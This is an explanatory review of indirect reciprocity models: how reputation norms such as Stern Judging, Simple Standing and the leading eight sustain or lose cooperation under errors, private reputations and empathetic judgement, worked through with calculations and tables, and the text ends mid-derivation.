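# Empathy, generosity, withholding and spatial structure in indirect reciprocity

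## How can reputation make it pay to help strangers?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that works through reputation. Someone helps a stranger, other people hear about it, and they later help the helper. In direct reciprocity, by contrast, the same two people meet repeatedly and return each other's favours. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and argued that moral systems are systems of this kind. Most of the theory belongs to evolutionary game theory, which assumes only that behaviour with high payoffs spreads through inheritance or imitation, not that people calculate rationally.

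Much of this theory assumes that a community shares one opinion of each member, which makes cooperation fairly easy to sustain. Cooperation is much harder to sustain when people form their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes. Researchers have proposed several remedies: judging a donor's choice from the donor's point of view, forgiving, withholding help or judgement, and dealing only with neighbours.

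### The donation game

Nearly all the models use the same game. One person, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. A donor who pays cooperates, and one who refuses defects.

Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient, with different partners. Each person ends with 5 − 1 = 4 if everyone helps and 0 if nobody does. A lone refuser among helpers gets 5, and a lone helper among refusers gets −1. Refusing leaves a person 1 better off whatever the others do, because the help they receive depends on a different donor, who doesn't know how they behaved when nobody is watching.

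If a fraction x of a large population helps, helpers earn 5x − 1 on average and refusers earn 5x. Refusers always earn 1 more, so if people copy those who do well, refusal spreads until nobody helps and everyone earns 0 instead of the 4 they would earn if everyone helped. Nowak (2006) concluded more generally, in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism supports it, and indirect reciprocity is one of the five mechanisms he describes.

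Reputation can make it worthwhile to help strangers because people who refuse may later be refused help themselves. Suppose donors refuse anyone they know has refused others, and they know a recipient's record with probability q. Refusing saves the donor c = 1 but risks the loss of a later benefit b = 5 with probability q, so helping is worthwhile only if q is above 0.2. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, derived the general condition q > c/b. People must also play long enough for a bad reputation to affect them. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which with these values is 1.5 if everyone knows everyone's record and 5 if q is 0.3. These conditions protect cooperation against people who never help, but not against people who always help, who are also a serious threat.

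### Rules for judging and rules for acting

A model of reputation needs an assessment rule, by which an observer decides whether a donor is now good or bad, and an action rule, by which a donor decides whether to help. Together they form a social norm, though writers often use "norm" for the assessment rule alone when everyone follows the same action rule. Three action rules are common. A discriminator helps recipients it regards as good and refuses those it regards as bad. An unconditional cooperator always helps, and an unconditional defector never does.

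Theorists sort assessment rules by how much an observer has to know. A first-order rule uses only the donor's act. A second-order rule adds the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation. With two possible acts and two possible reputations, there are 4 first-order rules, 16 rules up to second order and 256 up to third order, of which four matter most here.

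| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

All four rules judge behaviour towards good people in the same way and differ only in how they judge behaviour towards bad people. Under Simple Standing, a donor loses their good reputation only by refusing to help a good recipient. Under Stern Judging, exactly one action in each encounter earns a good reputation. Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether they help or refuse. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) calls this "grossly unfair", but notes that Shunning won a computer tournament with errors of perception and few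 rounds.

### Errors, and what "stable" means

People make two kinds of error. In an error of action, a donor means to help but fails because they lack the time, money or ability. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) follows the usual practice of assuming that intended help can fail but an intended refusal never turns into help by accident. In an error of assessment, an observer records the opposite of what the assessment rule prescribes.

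Small error rates matter a great deal because errors create the bad recipients over whom the rules differ. If discriminators all start with good reputations and never err, everyone helps everyone, there are no bad recipients, and the last two columns of the table never apply.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Peña and colleagues use the strict form, in which the resident strategy must earn more than every rare alternative. Discriminators who never err fail this test because an unconditional cooperator among them behaves and earns exactly as they do. The number of such cooperators can therefore drift upwards by chance, and once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them.

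The game with b = 5 and c = 1 shows how much the assessment rule matters. Suppose both error rates are 0.02, everyone agrees on each person's reputation, and almost everyone is a discriminator. Let g be the share of people with a good reputation.

Under Stern Judging or Simple Standing, a discriminator deserves a bad mark only when a gift to a good recipient fails, which happens in a fraction 0.02g of encounters. Allowing for observers' mistakes, g = 0.98(1 − 0.02g) + 0.02(0.02g), which gives g of about 0.96. Under Scoring or Shunning, a discriminator deserves a good mark only by meeting a good recipient and carrying the gift through, a fraction 0.98g. Then g = 0.98(0.98g) + 0.02(1 − 0.98g), and g is only about 0.34. Average earnings follow directly, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient:

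| Assessment rule | Share with a good name | Discriminator earns | Rare unconditional cooperator earns | Rare unconditional defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 34% | 1.32 | 3.73 | 0.10 |
| Simple Standing | 96% | 3.77 | 3.73 | 0.28 |
| Stern Judging | 96% | 3.77 | 3.55 | 0.28 |
| Shunning | 34% | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Under Scoring, the unconditional cooperator earns nearly three times as much as the discriminators and so takes over. Shunning keeps both intruders out, but two in three people have a bad reputation and about a third of recipients get help. Simple Standing and Stern Judging both keep the intruders out while maintaining a high level of help. Under Simple Standing, the unconditional cooperator keeps a good reputation and loses only what it gives to people with bad reputations, which leaves it at a disadvantage of 0.04. Under Stern Judging, those gifts also damage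 its reputation, and the disadvantage is about 0.21.

This is a simplified stability analysis, since a full one would test every alternative action rule, not just two. Even a full analysis starts from a population that already shares a strategy and tests whether a rare newcomer can do better, so it doesn't explain how a population would come to share that strategy. A simulation can address that question. The researcher sets up a population with mixed strategies, lets people play, has them copy strategies in proportion to their payoffs, adds occasional random mutations, and repeats this for thousands of generations. But the results may depend on the population size, the mutation rate and which strategies the researcher included.

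### From image scoring to the leading eight

Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 work, which started the modern theory, used both methods. In their simulations, every player had a numerical image score that rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Each player's strategy was a threshold k, and the player helped anyone whose score was at least k. In one run, 100 players began with random thresholds and took part in an average of 2.5 encounters per generation, too few for direct reciprocity to matter. After 166 generations, all players used k = 0, so they helped anyone whose score was not negative.

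When the researchers added mutation, at a probability of 0.001 per offspring, and let players meet more often, the populations cycled. Discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional cooperators drifted in among the discriminators, and defectors returned to exploit them. Cooperation lasted far longer in runs that excluded unconditional cooperators. It also depended on donors considering the recipient's record. When donors considered only their own scores, they helped in fewer than 0.1% of encounters.

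Scoring is the two-valued version of this scheme. The table of earnings already shows its weakness, which is that anyone who refuses to help a defector loses their own good name. The next discriminator to meet that person refuses in turn and becomes bad as well, so *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) calls a bad image contagious. Nowak and Sigmund themselves noted that discriminators who punish low scorers lower their own score. This happens because an observer who considers only the act cannot tell a punitive refusal from exploitation, a point *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) makes in explaining why richer norms are necessary.

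The solution was to excuse justified defection, meaning a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed such a norm, called standing, in the 1980s. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) then showed that when people make errors, image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity, but a standing strategy can be evolutionarily stable. Standing requires more memory and gossip than image scoring. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know the recipient's reputation, which depends on how that recipient treated someone else and what reputation that person had, and so on.

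In 2004 Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in *How should we define goodness?*, replaced the search for single good norms with an exhaustive one. They combined the 256 assessment rules of up to third order with the 16 possible action rules, which makes 4,096 social norms. Only eight kept cooperation high and were evolutionarily stable despite errors, and the field calls them the leading eight. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, traced their success to being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) spells out the shared requirements:

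- A good person who helps a good person stays good.
- Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad.
- A good person who refuses a bad person stays good.
- A bad person who helps a good person becomes good again.

These requirements fix five of the eight cases that a third-order rule must cover. The other three all involve a bad recipient: a good donor who helps, a bad donor who helps, and a bad donor who refuses. Each of these can be judged good or bad, which gives the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. The norms use the discriminator's action rule, except that in two of them a bad donor also helps a bad recipient, because helping restores the donor's good reputation and refusing would not.

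Simple Standing and Stern Judging are the only two of the leading eight that ignore the donor's previous reputation. Scoring and Shunning fail the third requirement. As errors become rare, all eight bring cooperation close to 100%, according to *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023). *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) later characterised all the norms that are evolutionarily stable under shared reputations and found the leading eight among them.

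In later work, Ohtsuki and Iwasa pointed out that their search had examined only populations where everyone used the same strategy. Simulations fill part of that gap. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own assessment rule of up to third order. People copied successful members of their tribe, with errors and mutations. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. Stern Judging became the prevailing norm across the benefits they tried, even though more elaborate rules were available. That result depends partly on competition between tribes, which is a stronger assumption than imitation among individuals. There is also some evidence that people could reach the leading eight from a bad start. In the simulations of *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents that began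 as unconditional defectors could learn each of the eight strategies when the matching assessment rule was in force.

### Judging others by the rule one follows

To learn what makes the eight successful norms succeed, Peña and colleagues looked for a common element in a much larger space of norms. In their version, both players act at once, and an observer can consider both players' reputations and both acts. This allows 65,536 assessment rules. Pairing each of these with each of the 16 action rules gives 1,048,576 combinations, which the paper calls "moral systems".

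The researchers also extended their analysis from the donation game to three classes of dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, which includes the donation game as a special case, refusing earns a player more whatever the other player does. In a snowdrift game, the best reply to a refusal is to cooperate, and in a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other. For each system, the researchers computed how often people cooperate and the share of possible payoffs for which the resident strategy earns more than every rare alternative. They then averaged that share over the three classes.

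With both error rates at 0.02, a group of 1,024 systems was clearly separated from the rest by being both highly stable and highly cooperative. In all of them, people in good standing help others in good standing and refuse to help those in bad standing. The assessment rule is also "consistent" with the action rule, meaning that when the partner follows the action rule, observers call a person good if, and only if, that person follows it too.

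The four rules in the first table differ in how closely observers' verdicts match what discriminators do. Discriminators refuse to help bad people, but under Scoring and Shunning, observers judge them bad for refusing. Under Simple Standing, observers judge them good, but a smaller mismatch remains because donors who help bad people are also judged good, even though they break the discriminator's rule. Verdicts and conduct match in all four cases only under Stern Judging.

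Consistency works because discriminators need to help people who play as they do and no one else, and they have only reputation to go by. Peña and colleagues prove that, when donors make no errors of action, a system is consistent if and only if residents have a good reputation strictly more often than any newcomer who departs from their strategy. Without consistency, some such newcomer has a good reputation at least as often as the residents, so discriminators end up helping it too.

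How far this revises the older theory depends on the game. Only two of the leading eight norms are consistent, Stern Judging and a third-order norm called Consistent Standing. But all eight remain stable in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game, when errors are vanishingly rare. The six inconsistent norms have problems in other games. Four of them, including Simple Standing, count helping a bad person as good. Those four lose to unconditional cooperators in stag hunts, where matching a partner's cooperation yields a higher payoff than exploiting it.

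Stern Judging also fails in some snowdrift games. For a cooperative system to be stable in all three classes of game as errors become vanishingly rare, it needs a consistent assessment rule and discriminators who are also contrite, meaning that they help anyone while their own reputation is bad. Consistent Standing is the only one of the leading eight that meets both conditions. In the donation game alone, consistency is not strictly required, but it explains why some norms are stable by a wide margin.

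### One shared opinion, or many

Peña and colleagues, like Ohtsuki and Iwasa before them, assume that reputations are public. A single observer judges each encounter, and gossip or a central authority spreads the judgment to everyone. eBay's buyer and seller ratings are close to this. Public reputations can be wrong, but everyone shares the same mistake, so they understand why a donor acts on it.

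With private reputations each observer keeps an opinion of their own. Nowak and Sigmund already modelled this in 1998, by letting only the recipient and some randomly chosen onlookers update a donor's score. With about ten onlookers per encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, where each onlooker saw a smaller part of what went on. To keep track of who thought what, the model needed a table with an entry for every pair of people. Such a table is now called an image matrix. Here is one for four people, with a row for each person's opinions:

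| Opinion held by | of Ann | of Ben | of Cara | of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | good | good | good | bad |
| Ben | good | good | good | good |
| Cara | good | good | good | bad |
| Dan | good | good | good | good |

If reputations were public, all the verdicts in a column would match. The verdicts in Dan's column differ, perhaps because Ann and Cara misread something he did. His goodness, the share of the population that regards him as good, is one half.

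Suppose Ann now meets Dan as a donor and refuses him, and all four see it and judge by Stern Judging. Ann and Cara think Dan is bad, so to them the refusal was right and Ann stays good. Ben and Dan think Dan is good, so they now mark Ann as bad. Nobody has made a new mistake, but the group now disagrees about two people instead of one. In this way, norms that work well when reputations are public can collapse when reputations are private.

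## Why do norms that work with public reputations fail with private ones?

Ann's refusal left Ben and Dan thinking badly of her, and the disagreement can go on spreading without any further mistake. Suppose Ben now meets Ann as a donor and refuses her. Ben and Dan approve, but Ann and Cara still think Ann is good, so they mark Ben as bad. Then Cara meets Ben and refuses him. Ann and Cara approve, and Ben and Dan mark Cara as bad. After these three refusals the image matrix looks like this:

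| Opinion held by | of Ann | of Ben | of Cara | of Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | good | bad | good | bad |
| Ben | bad | good | bad | good |
| Cara | good | bad | good | bad |
| Dan | bad | good | bad | good |

One disagreement about Dan has split the group into two camps, each of which thinks well of its own members and badly of the others. Under Stern Judging, the split lasts unless someone makes a mistake that happens to repair it. When Ann helps Cara, Ben and Dan see her help someone they consider bad, so they still think Ann is bad.

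All four people followed the same norm and saw the same acts. The norm still fails because donors act on their own opinion of the recipient, while observers judge those donors by a different opinion. Under empathetic judgement, an observer would have judged Ann by Ann's own opinion of Dan and excused her.

### Which norms pass a disagreement on

Other norms spread disagreement less readily. Take two observers who disagree about a recipient and watch the same donor, with no new errors. Their verdicts follow from the assessment rules:

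| Assessment rule | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | both say good | both say bad |
| Simple Standing | both say good | they disagree |
| Stern Judging | they disagree | they disagree |
| Shunning | they disagree | both say bad |

Under Scoring, observers ignore the recipient's reputation, so a disagreement about the recipient never affects their view of the donor. But Scoring, which does not excuse justified defection, already fails when reputations are public.

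Under Simple Standing, a disagreement spreads only through refusals, and any act of help removes it. If Ann helps Ben after refusing Dan, all four people regard her as good again. In a population where most people help, most encounters therefore restore agreement. Shunning also restores agreement, but only by making everyone think the donor is bad. Under Stern Judging, neither helping nor refusing restores agreement.

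### Why Stern Judging ends in an even split

A short calculation shows where Stern Judging leads in a large population of discriminators. Let g be their average goodness and e the rate of assessment errors, and suppose there are no errors of action. There are three cases:

- With probability g², the donor and the observer both think the recipient is good. The donor helps, and the observer approves unless he or she makes an error.
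- With probability 2g(1 − g), they disagree about the recipient. Whatever the donor does is wrong in the observer's eyes, so the donor gets a good name only through an error.
- With probability (1 − g)², they both think the recipient is bad. The donor refuses, and the observer approves unless he or she makes an error.

Once reputations have settled, the share of good verdicts must equal g itself:

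g = g²(1 − e) + 2e·g(1 − g) + (1 − g)²(1 − e)

This equation has two solutions. One is g = 1/2, whatever the error rate e. The other is (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is impossible for any positive error rate because it is greater than 1. If nobody makes errors, the second solution equals 1 and everyone can keep a good reputation, but that state is unstable. If a small share d of opinions turns bad, about 2d are bad after the next round of judgements, because either the donor or the observer may hold the bad opinion.

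With e = 0.02 and everyone starting with a good name, the share of good reputations falls to 98%, 94%, 88%, 77%, 64%, 54% and then 50% over successive rounds of judgement. In *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) generalised these equations to cover errors of action and mixed populations. They proved that, with errors, reputations converge to a single equilibrium under each of five common norms, so a better starting point would not raise the final share under Stern Judging.

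An even split between good and bad reputations undermines cooperation because defectors are then judged good as often as discriminators. An observer judges an unconditional defector good either for refusing someone the observer thinks is bad or by error. If g is the share of people the observer thinks are good and e is the error rate, this happens with probability (1 − g)(1 − e) + g·e, which is one half when g = 1/2. With a benefit b = 5 and a cost c = 1, discriminators receive help half the time and give it half the time, earning 2. A defector receives just as much help and gives none, earning 2.5. The defector's advantage is c/2 however large the benefit is, so defectors always invade.

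### One observer per act, or a crowd

The calculation multiplies g by g, which is correct only if the donor's and the observer's opinions of the recipient are independent. If both had watched the recipient's last act, their opinions would not be independent. In a large population where each act has only one observer, the opinions are independent because any two people base them on different acts.

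Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2018) used the single-observer assumption in *A solution for private assessment in indirect reciprocity using solitary observation*. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) call this assumption strict and extreme in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, but explain that without it, theorists face infinitely many equations for the joint probabilities of different people's opinions.

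Solitary observation also puts discriminators at a disadvantage. If a donor's opinion of the recipient is unrelated to the observer's, a discriminator looks to observers like someone who helps at random with probability g. Under any norm that ignores the donor's previous reputation, a discriminator then earns a weighted average of what an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector would earn, so discriminators can never do better than both rivals.

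This helps to explain the results of *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021). The paper compared 258 strategies with assessment rules of up to third order, assuming that only a few people observe each act. Without errors, no rival could displace 15 of the cooperative strategies, counting a tie as successful resistance. With errors, only unconditional defection remained stable.

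When everyone watches every act, consensus decays more slowly than with solitary observers, but opinion still ends up evenly split. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) derived how a recipient's goodness p determines the donor's. Under Stern Judging, a donor who helps ends up with an average goodness of e + (1 − 2e)p, and one who refuses ends up with an average of 1 − e − (1 − 2e)p. In both cases, the donor's distance from an even split is 1 − 2e times the recipient's. With e = 0.02, each judgement removes 4% of the remaining consensus, and half of it is gone after 17 successive judgements.

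Under Simple Standing, a donor who helps gets a goodness of 1 − e whatever people thought of the recipient. This resets opinion and keeps goodness high. The following table applies these formulas with b = 5, c = 1, e = 0.02 and no errors of action:

| Norm and observers | Goodness of discriminators | Discriminator earns | Rare unconditional cooperator earns | Rare unconditional defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
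| Stern Judging, public | 98% | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| Stern Judging, private | 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Simple Standing, public | 98% | 3.92 | 3.90 | 0.20 |
| Simple Standing, private, one observer per act | 87.5% | 3.50 | 3.90 | 0.70 |
| Simple Standing, private, everyone watches | 96% | 3.84 | 3.90 | 0.29 |

A crowd helps discriminators under Simple Standing because nearly everyone thinks well of most people and badly of the same few. About half of all refusals are then directed at people whom almost everyone thinks badly of, and these refusals do the donor little harm. But unconditional cooperators still earn slightly more than discriminators at this ratio of benefit to cost, and they allow defectors to spread.

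### The leading eight in simulations

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all of the leading eight when players could miss or misread what others did. In each encounter, the donor and recipient learned what the donor did, and every other player saw it with probability 0.9. Each person who learned of the act misread it with probability 0.05, taking help for refusal or refusal for help. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) reprinted the study with its proofs and additional simulations.

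The researchers first fixed everyone's strategy to see what opinions would form. Each population had 30 players who followed one of the eight norms, 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 unconditional defectors, and went through two million encounters. In a second set of simulations, 50 players could change strategy by imitation, and mutations were very rare. The only strategies available were one of the eight norms, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. These simulations used b = 5 and c = 1.

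The next table combines the two sets of results. The second column gives each norm's verdicts on the three actions toward a bad recipient that distinguish the eight norms: help from a good donor, help from a bad donor, and refusal by a bad donor. The next three columns show how often the norm's followers regarded each kind of player as good. The last column shows how much of the time the norm prevailed when strategies could change.

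| Norm | Three verdicts | Own kind | Unconditional cooperators | Unconditional defectors | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | good, good, bad | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | bad, good, bad | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, Simple Standing | good, good, good | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | good, bad, good | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad, good, good | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
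| L6, Stern Judging | bad, bad, good | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, Staying | good, bad, bad | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, Judging | bad, bad, bad | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stern Judging again produced an even split. Under Judging, everyone came to see everyone else as bad, so its followers behaved exactly like defectors, and Judging and defection each prevailed half the time by chance.

L3 to L6, the norms in the middle of the table, failed for a different reason. Under these norms, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good, so defectors could gain good reputations by refusing to help each other. The more defectors there were, the more often this happened. Defection prevailed more than 99% of the time under all four norms.

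Standing and Staying block that route, but under both norms unconditional cooperators had even better reputations than the norm's followers. Populations therefore cycled, with cooperators replacing the norm's followers, defectors replacing the cooperators, and the norm eventually returning. Defection prevailed 66% of the time with Standing and 70% with Staying, so average cooperation was at most about 34% and 30%, respectively.

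Consistent Standing did best because its followers judged good donors as bad for helping bad recipients, which limited the spread of unconditional cooperators. But its followers also often judged each other as bad. Even when everyone followed Consistent Standing and observed every act, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. When strategies could change, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65% at any of the benefits, error rates and observation probabilities that Hilbe and colleagues tried.

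Even this partial success depended on including few rival strategies. Schmid reports that in further simulations, followers of Consistent Standing lost to a variant when the benefit was between 1.5 and 5 times the cost. The variant differed only in judging a good donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient. Cooperation was highest with more frequent mutation, when between 1% and 10% of strategy changes were random. At these rates, followers of Standing or Staying could coexist with unconditional cooperators for long periods.

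The researchers also calculated what happens after a single disagreement if everyone observes every act and no further errors occur. At the start, everyone regards everyone else as good, except that one player thinks one other player is bad. Under Standing, Consistent Standing, Simple Standing or L5, agreement always returns. Under Stern Judging or Judging, agreement returns with probability 1 − 1/N, where N is the population size. With probability 1/N, the player who disagreed ends up in permanent mutual hostility with everyone else.

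For 50 people, that is a 98% chance of recovery, but Stern Judging still collapses because recovery is slow. The formula for the average recovery time gives about 175 encounters, and in each one all 50 people could misread an act. At an error rate of 5%, they make an average of 2.5 new mistakes per encounter. Even at 0.1%, they make about nine while recovering from the first. Under Standing, Simple Standing, L4 and Staying, recovery time grows only in proportion to the population, and in a large population one mistake typically causes no further refusals.

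### Which norms can be stable

With public reputations, Simple Standing and Stern Judging are equally easy to keep stable. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives the same requirement for both:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)]

Here μ is the rate of assessment errors, μₑ is the chance that intended help fails, and ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If μ and μₑ are 0.02 and ε is zero, the benefit needs to be only 1.06 times the cost. Stern Judging even has an advantage, because people who depart from its action rule lose more. But the proof covers only public reputations, so the result may not hold for private ones.

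Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, did the corresponding analysis for private reputations. They considered all 16 assessment rules of up to second order in a large population where everyone watches every act. All players acted as discriminators and differed only in how they assessed others. The researchers tested each rule against rare followers of each of the other 15. Only three could be stable: Simple Standing, Shunning, and a rule under which observers call everyone bad.

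The last of these is always stable, because its followers almost never help anyone. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range of conditions, and its cooperation rate is about equal to the error rate e, so it is about 2% when e is 2%. Simple Standing is therefore the only rule of the 16 that supports stable cooperation, at a rate of about 1 − 2e when errors are rare.

Simple Standing works because its followers can still tell each other from defectors. To a first approximation, with an error rate of e, a share 1 − 2e of its followers have a goodness of 1 − e, while a share 1 − 3e of defectors have a goodness of 2e. If the error rate is 2%, 96% of followers have a good name with 98% of the population, and 94% of defectors have a good name with only 4%.

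Scoring invades Simple Standing when the benefit of helping is too small, and a rule that rates everyone as good invades when the benefit is too large. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that, at an error rate of 10%, Simple Standing was stable when the benefit was 3 times the cost, but not when it was 1.1 times or less, or 20 times or more. The stable range widens as errors become rarer.

Stern Judging is one of four rules under which everyone ends up with a goodness of one half. It is never stable, because followers of Shunning or of the rule of judging everyone bad can invade it at any benefit-to-cost ratio.

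Their later paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, extended the approach to norms that use the donor's previous reputation. It tested the leading eight only against unconditional cooperators and defectors, so it can rule out stability but not fully establish it. The results depend mainly on how observers judge a donor who helps a bad recipient.

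Under Standing, Simple Standing, L4 and Staying, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good. Two observers who disagree about the recipient therefore still agree about the donor, and cooperation comes close to its maximum when assessment errors are rare. But unconditional cooperators also keep their good reputations. When errors are rare, these norms resist both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors only if the benefit of helping is between one and two times the cost.

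Under Consistent Standing and L5, the same donor becomes bad, so disagreements spread, but not indefinitely, because a bad donor can regain a good reputation by helping anyone, whatever observers think of the recipient. Cooperation settles at around 80% when errors are rare. The norms are stable over a wider range of benefits because unconditional cooperators sometimes lose their good reputations.

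Stern Judging and Judging offer no such way back, because they count help to a bad recipient as bad whoever gives it, and cooperation stays at or below one half. The six better norms therefore involve a trade-off, since treating help to a bad person as harmless keeps observers in agreement, but treating it as wrong exposes unconditional cooperators.

### Why the two methods disagree about Simple Standing

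Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that Simple Standing could sustain nearly full cooperation, whereas in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations it almost never prevailed. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference to method. They tested evolutionary stability in a very large population, while the simulations tracked how likely a new strategy was to take over a small population through imitation and chance. This explanation is correct, but two more specific differences explain much of the conflict.

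First, the rivals in the 2023 analysis did not include a true unconditional cooperator, which never refuses to help anyone. The closest was a player that tries to judge everyone good. It still makes assessment errors, so it refuses to help a share e of recipients and loses some of its good reputation.

A calculation from the 2023 paper's assumptions shows that, at an error rate of 5%, Simple Standing resists the error-prone cooperator until the benefit reaches about 6.4 times the cost, but resists the true unconditional cooperator only up to about 2 times. Hilbe and colleagues' main simulations used a ratio of 5, which lies between these limits. Simple Standing can therefore be stable against the rivals in one study and lose to a rival in the other, even when the benefit, cost and error rate are the same.

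But that can't be the whole explanation, because Hilbe and colleagues also varied the benefit, and cooperation under Simple Standing stayed low throughout. The second difference is that in a long simulation, the population has to return to cooperation after defectors have taken over, and a stability analysis doesn't test whether it can.

Under Simple Standing, a population of defectors rarely returns to cooperation. Suppose one follower of the norm arrives in such a population and regards a share y of the defectors as good. A defector who refuses to help a good person becomes bad, and one who refuses to help a bad person becomes good. If assessments are wrong with probability e, then y = e·y + (1 − e)(1 − y), which gives y = 1/2. The newcomer therefore helps half of the defectors it meets and gets nothing in return. In the simulations, a single newcomer took over a population of defectors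 with probability below 0.001, compared with 0.02 for a newcomer that did as well as everyone else.

Under Staying, a defector who refuses to help a bad person keeps its bad reputation, so a newcomer wastes little help on defectors. This is why populations with access to Staying could recover from defection, while those with only Simple Standing almost never did.

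## Does judging a donor from the donor's own viewpoint restore cooperation?

In the example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, if Ben and Dan had judged Ann's refusal by her own opinion of Dan, they would have approved of it, and the group would still have disagreed only about Dan.

Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) modelled this idea in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*. An observer judges a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability E, and by the observer's own opinion with probability 1 − E. All judgement is egocentric at E = 0, as in the models of the previous section, and empathetic at E = 1.

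In the model, empathy is a way of judging people by working out how things look to them. It doesn't require sharing their feelings or being lenient. Under Stern Judging, if Ann helps somebody she considers bad, an egocentric observer who considers the recipient good approves, but an empathetic observer condemns her. Psychologists also study empathy as a trait that makes people kinder. von Bieberstein, Essl and Friedrich (2021), in *Empathy*, found that people in a laboratory gave more money to recipients who had scored high on an empathy questionnaire. A high score served as a sign that the recipient was kind.

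An empathetic observer can judge a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient without adopting that opinion. *A mathematical look at empathy* (Masuda and Santos, 2019), a commentary on the model, describes an observer, Chloe, who accepts that Bob is bad because Alice thinks so. In the model itself, however, Chloe keeps her own opinion of Bob and changes only her judgment of Alice, so she can excuse Alice for refusing to help Bob and still help him herself.

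### How much empathy is enough?

The model assumes a very large population in which everyone follows the same norm and each observer judges a donor on a different encounter. Intended help fails with probability e₁, and an observer records the wrong mark with probability e₂. Let h be the chance that a donor gets a good mark for trying to help when helping is right. This happens if the help succeeds and the observer records the mark correctly, or if the help fails and the observer records a good mark by mistake, so h = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.

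For a population of discriminators under Stern Judging, goodness g then has to satisfy

g = E·[g·h + (1 − g)(1 − e₂)] + (1 − E)·[g²·h + g(1 − g)(1 − h + e₂) + (1 − g)²(1 − e₂)]

The first square bracket covers empathetic observers. With probability g the donor thinks the recipient is good and tries to help, and the observer approves with probability h. Otherwise the donor refuses, and the observer approves unless he or she makes an error. The bracket does not include the observer's own opinion of the recipient.

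The second bracket is the egocentric calculation from the previous section, with errors of action added. Its middle term covers disagreements about the recipient. In these cases, a donor gets a good mark only by chance, with probability 1 − h after trying to help and e₂ after refusing.

Now set both error rates at 0.02, which makes h = 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. Multiplying out the brackets gives:

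- At E = 0, 1.8816g² − 2.9008g + 0.98 = 0. The solutions are 0.50 and 1.04, and goodness can't exceed 1, so g = 0.50.
- At E = 0.5, 0.9408g² − 1.96g + 0.98 = 0. The solutions are 0.83 and 1.25, so g = 0.83.
- At E = 1, the squared term disappears and 1.0192g = 0.98, so g = 0.96.

Whether discriminators can keep out a rare defector depends on how the defector's goodness compares with theirs. The defector's goodness is g_D = g·e₂ + (1 − g)(1 − e₂), as in the previous section. Empathy doesn't change it, because a defector's opinions of others are on average as favourable as an observer's.

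Discriminators earn (1 − e₁)(b − c)g, since they receive help from a share g of the population and offer it to the same share. A defector earns (1 − e₁)b·g_D. Discriminators therefore do better when

b/c > g / (g − g_D)

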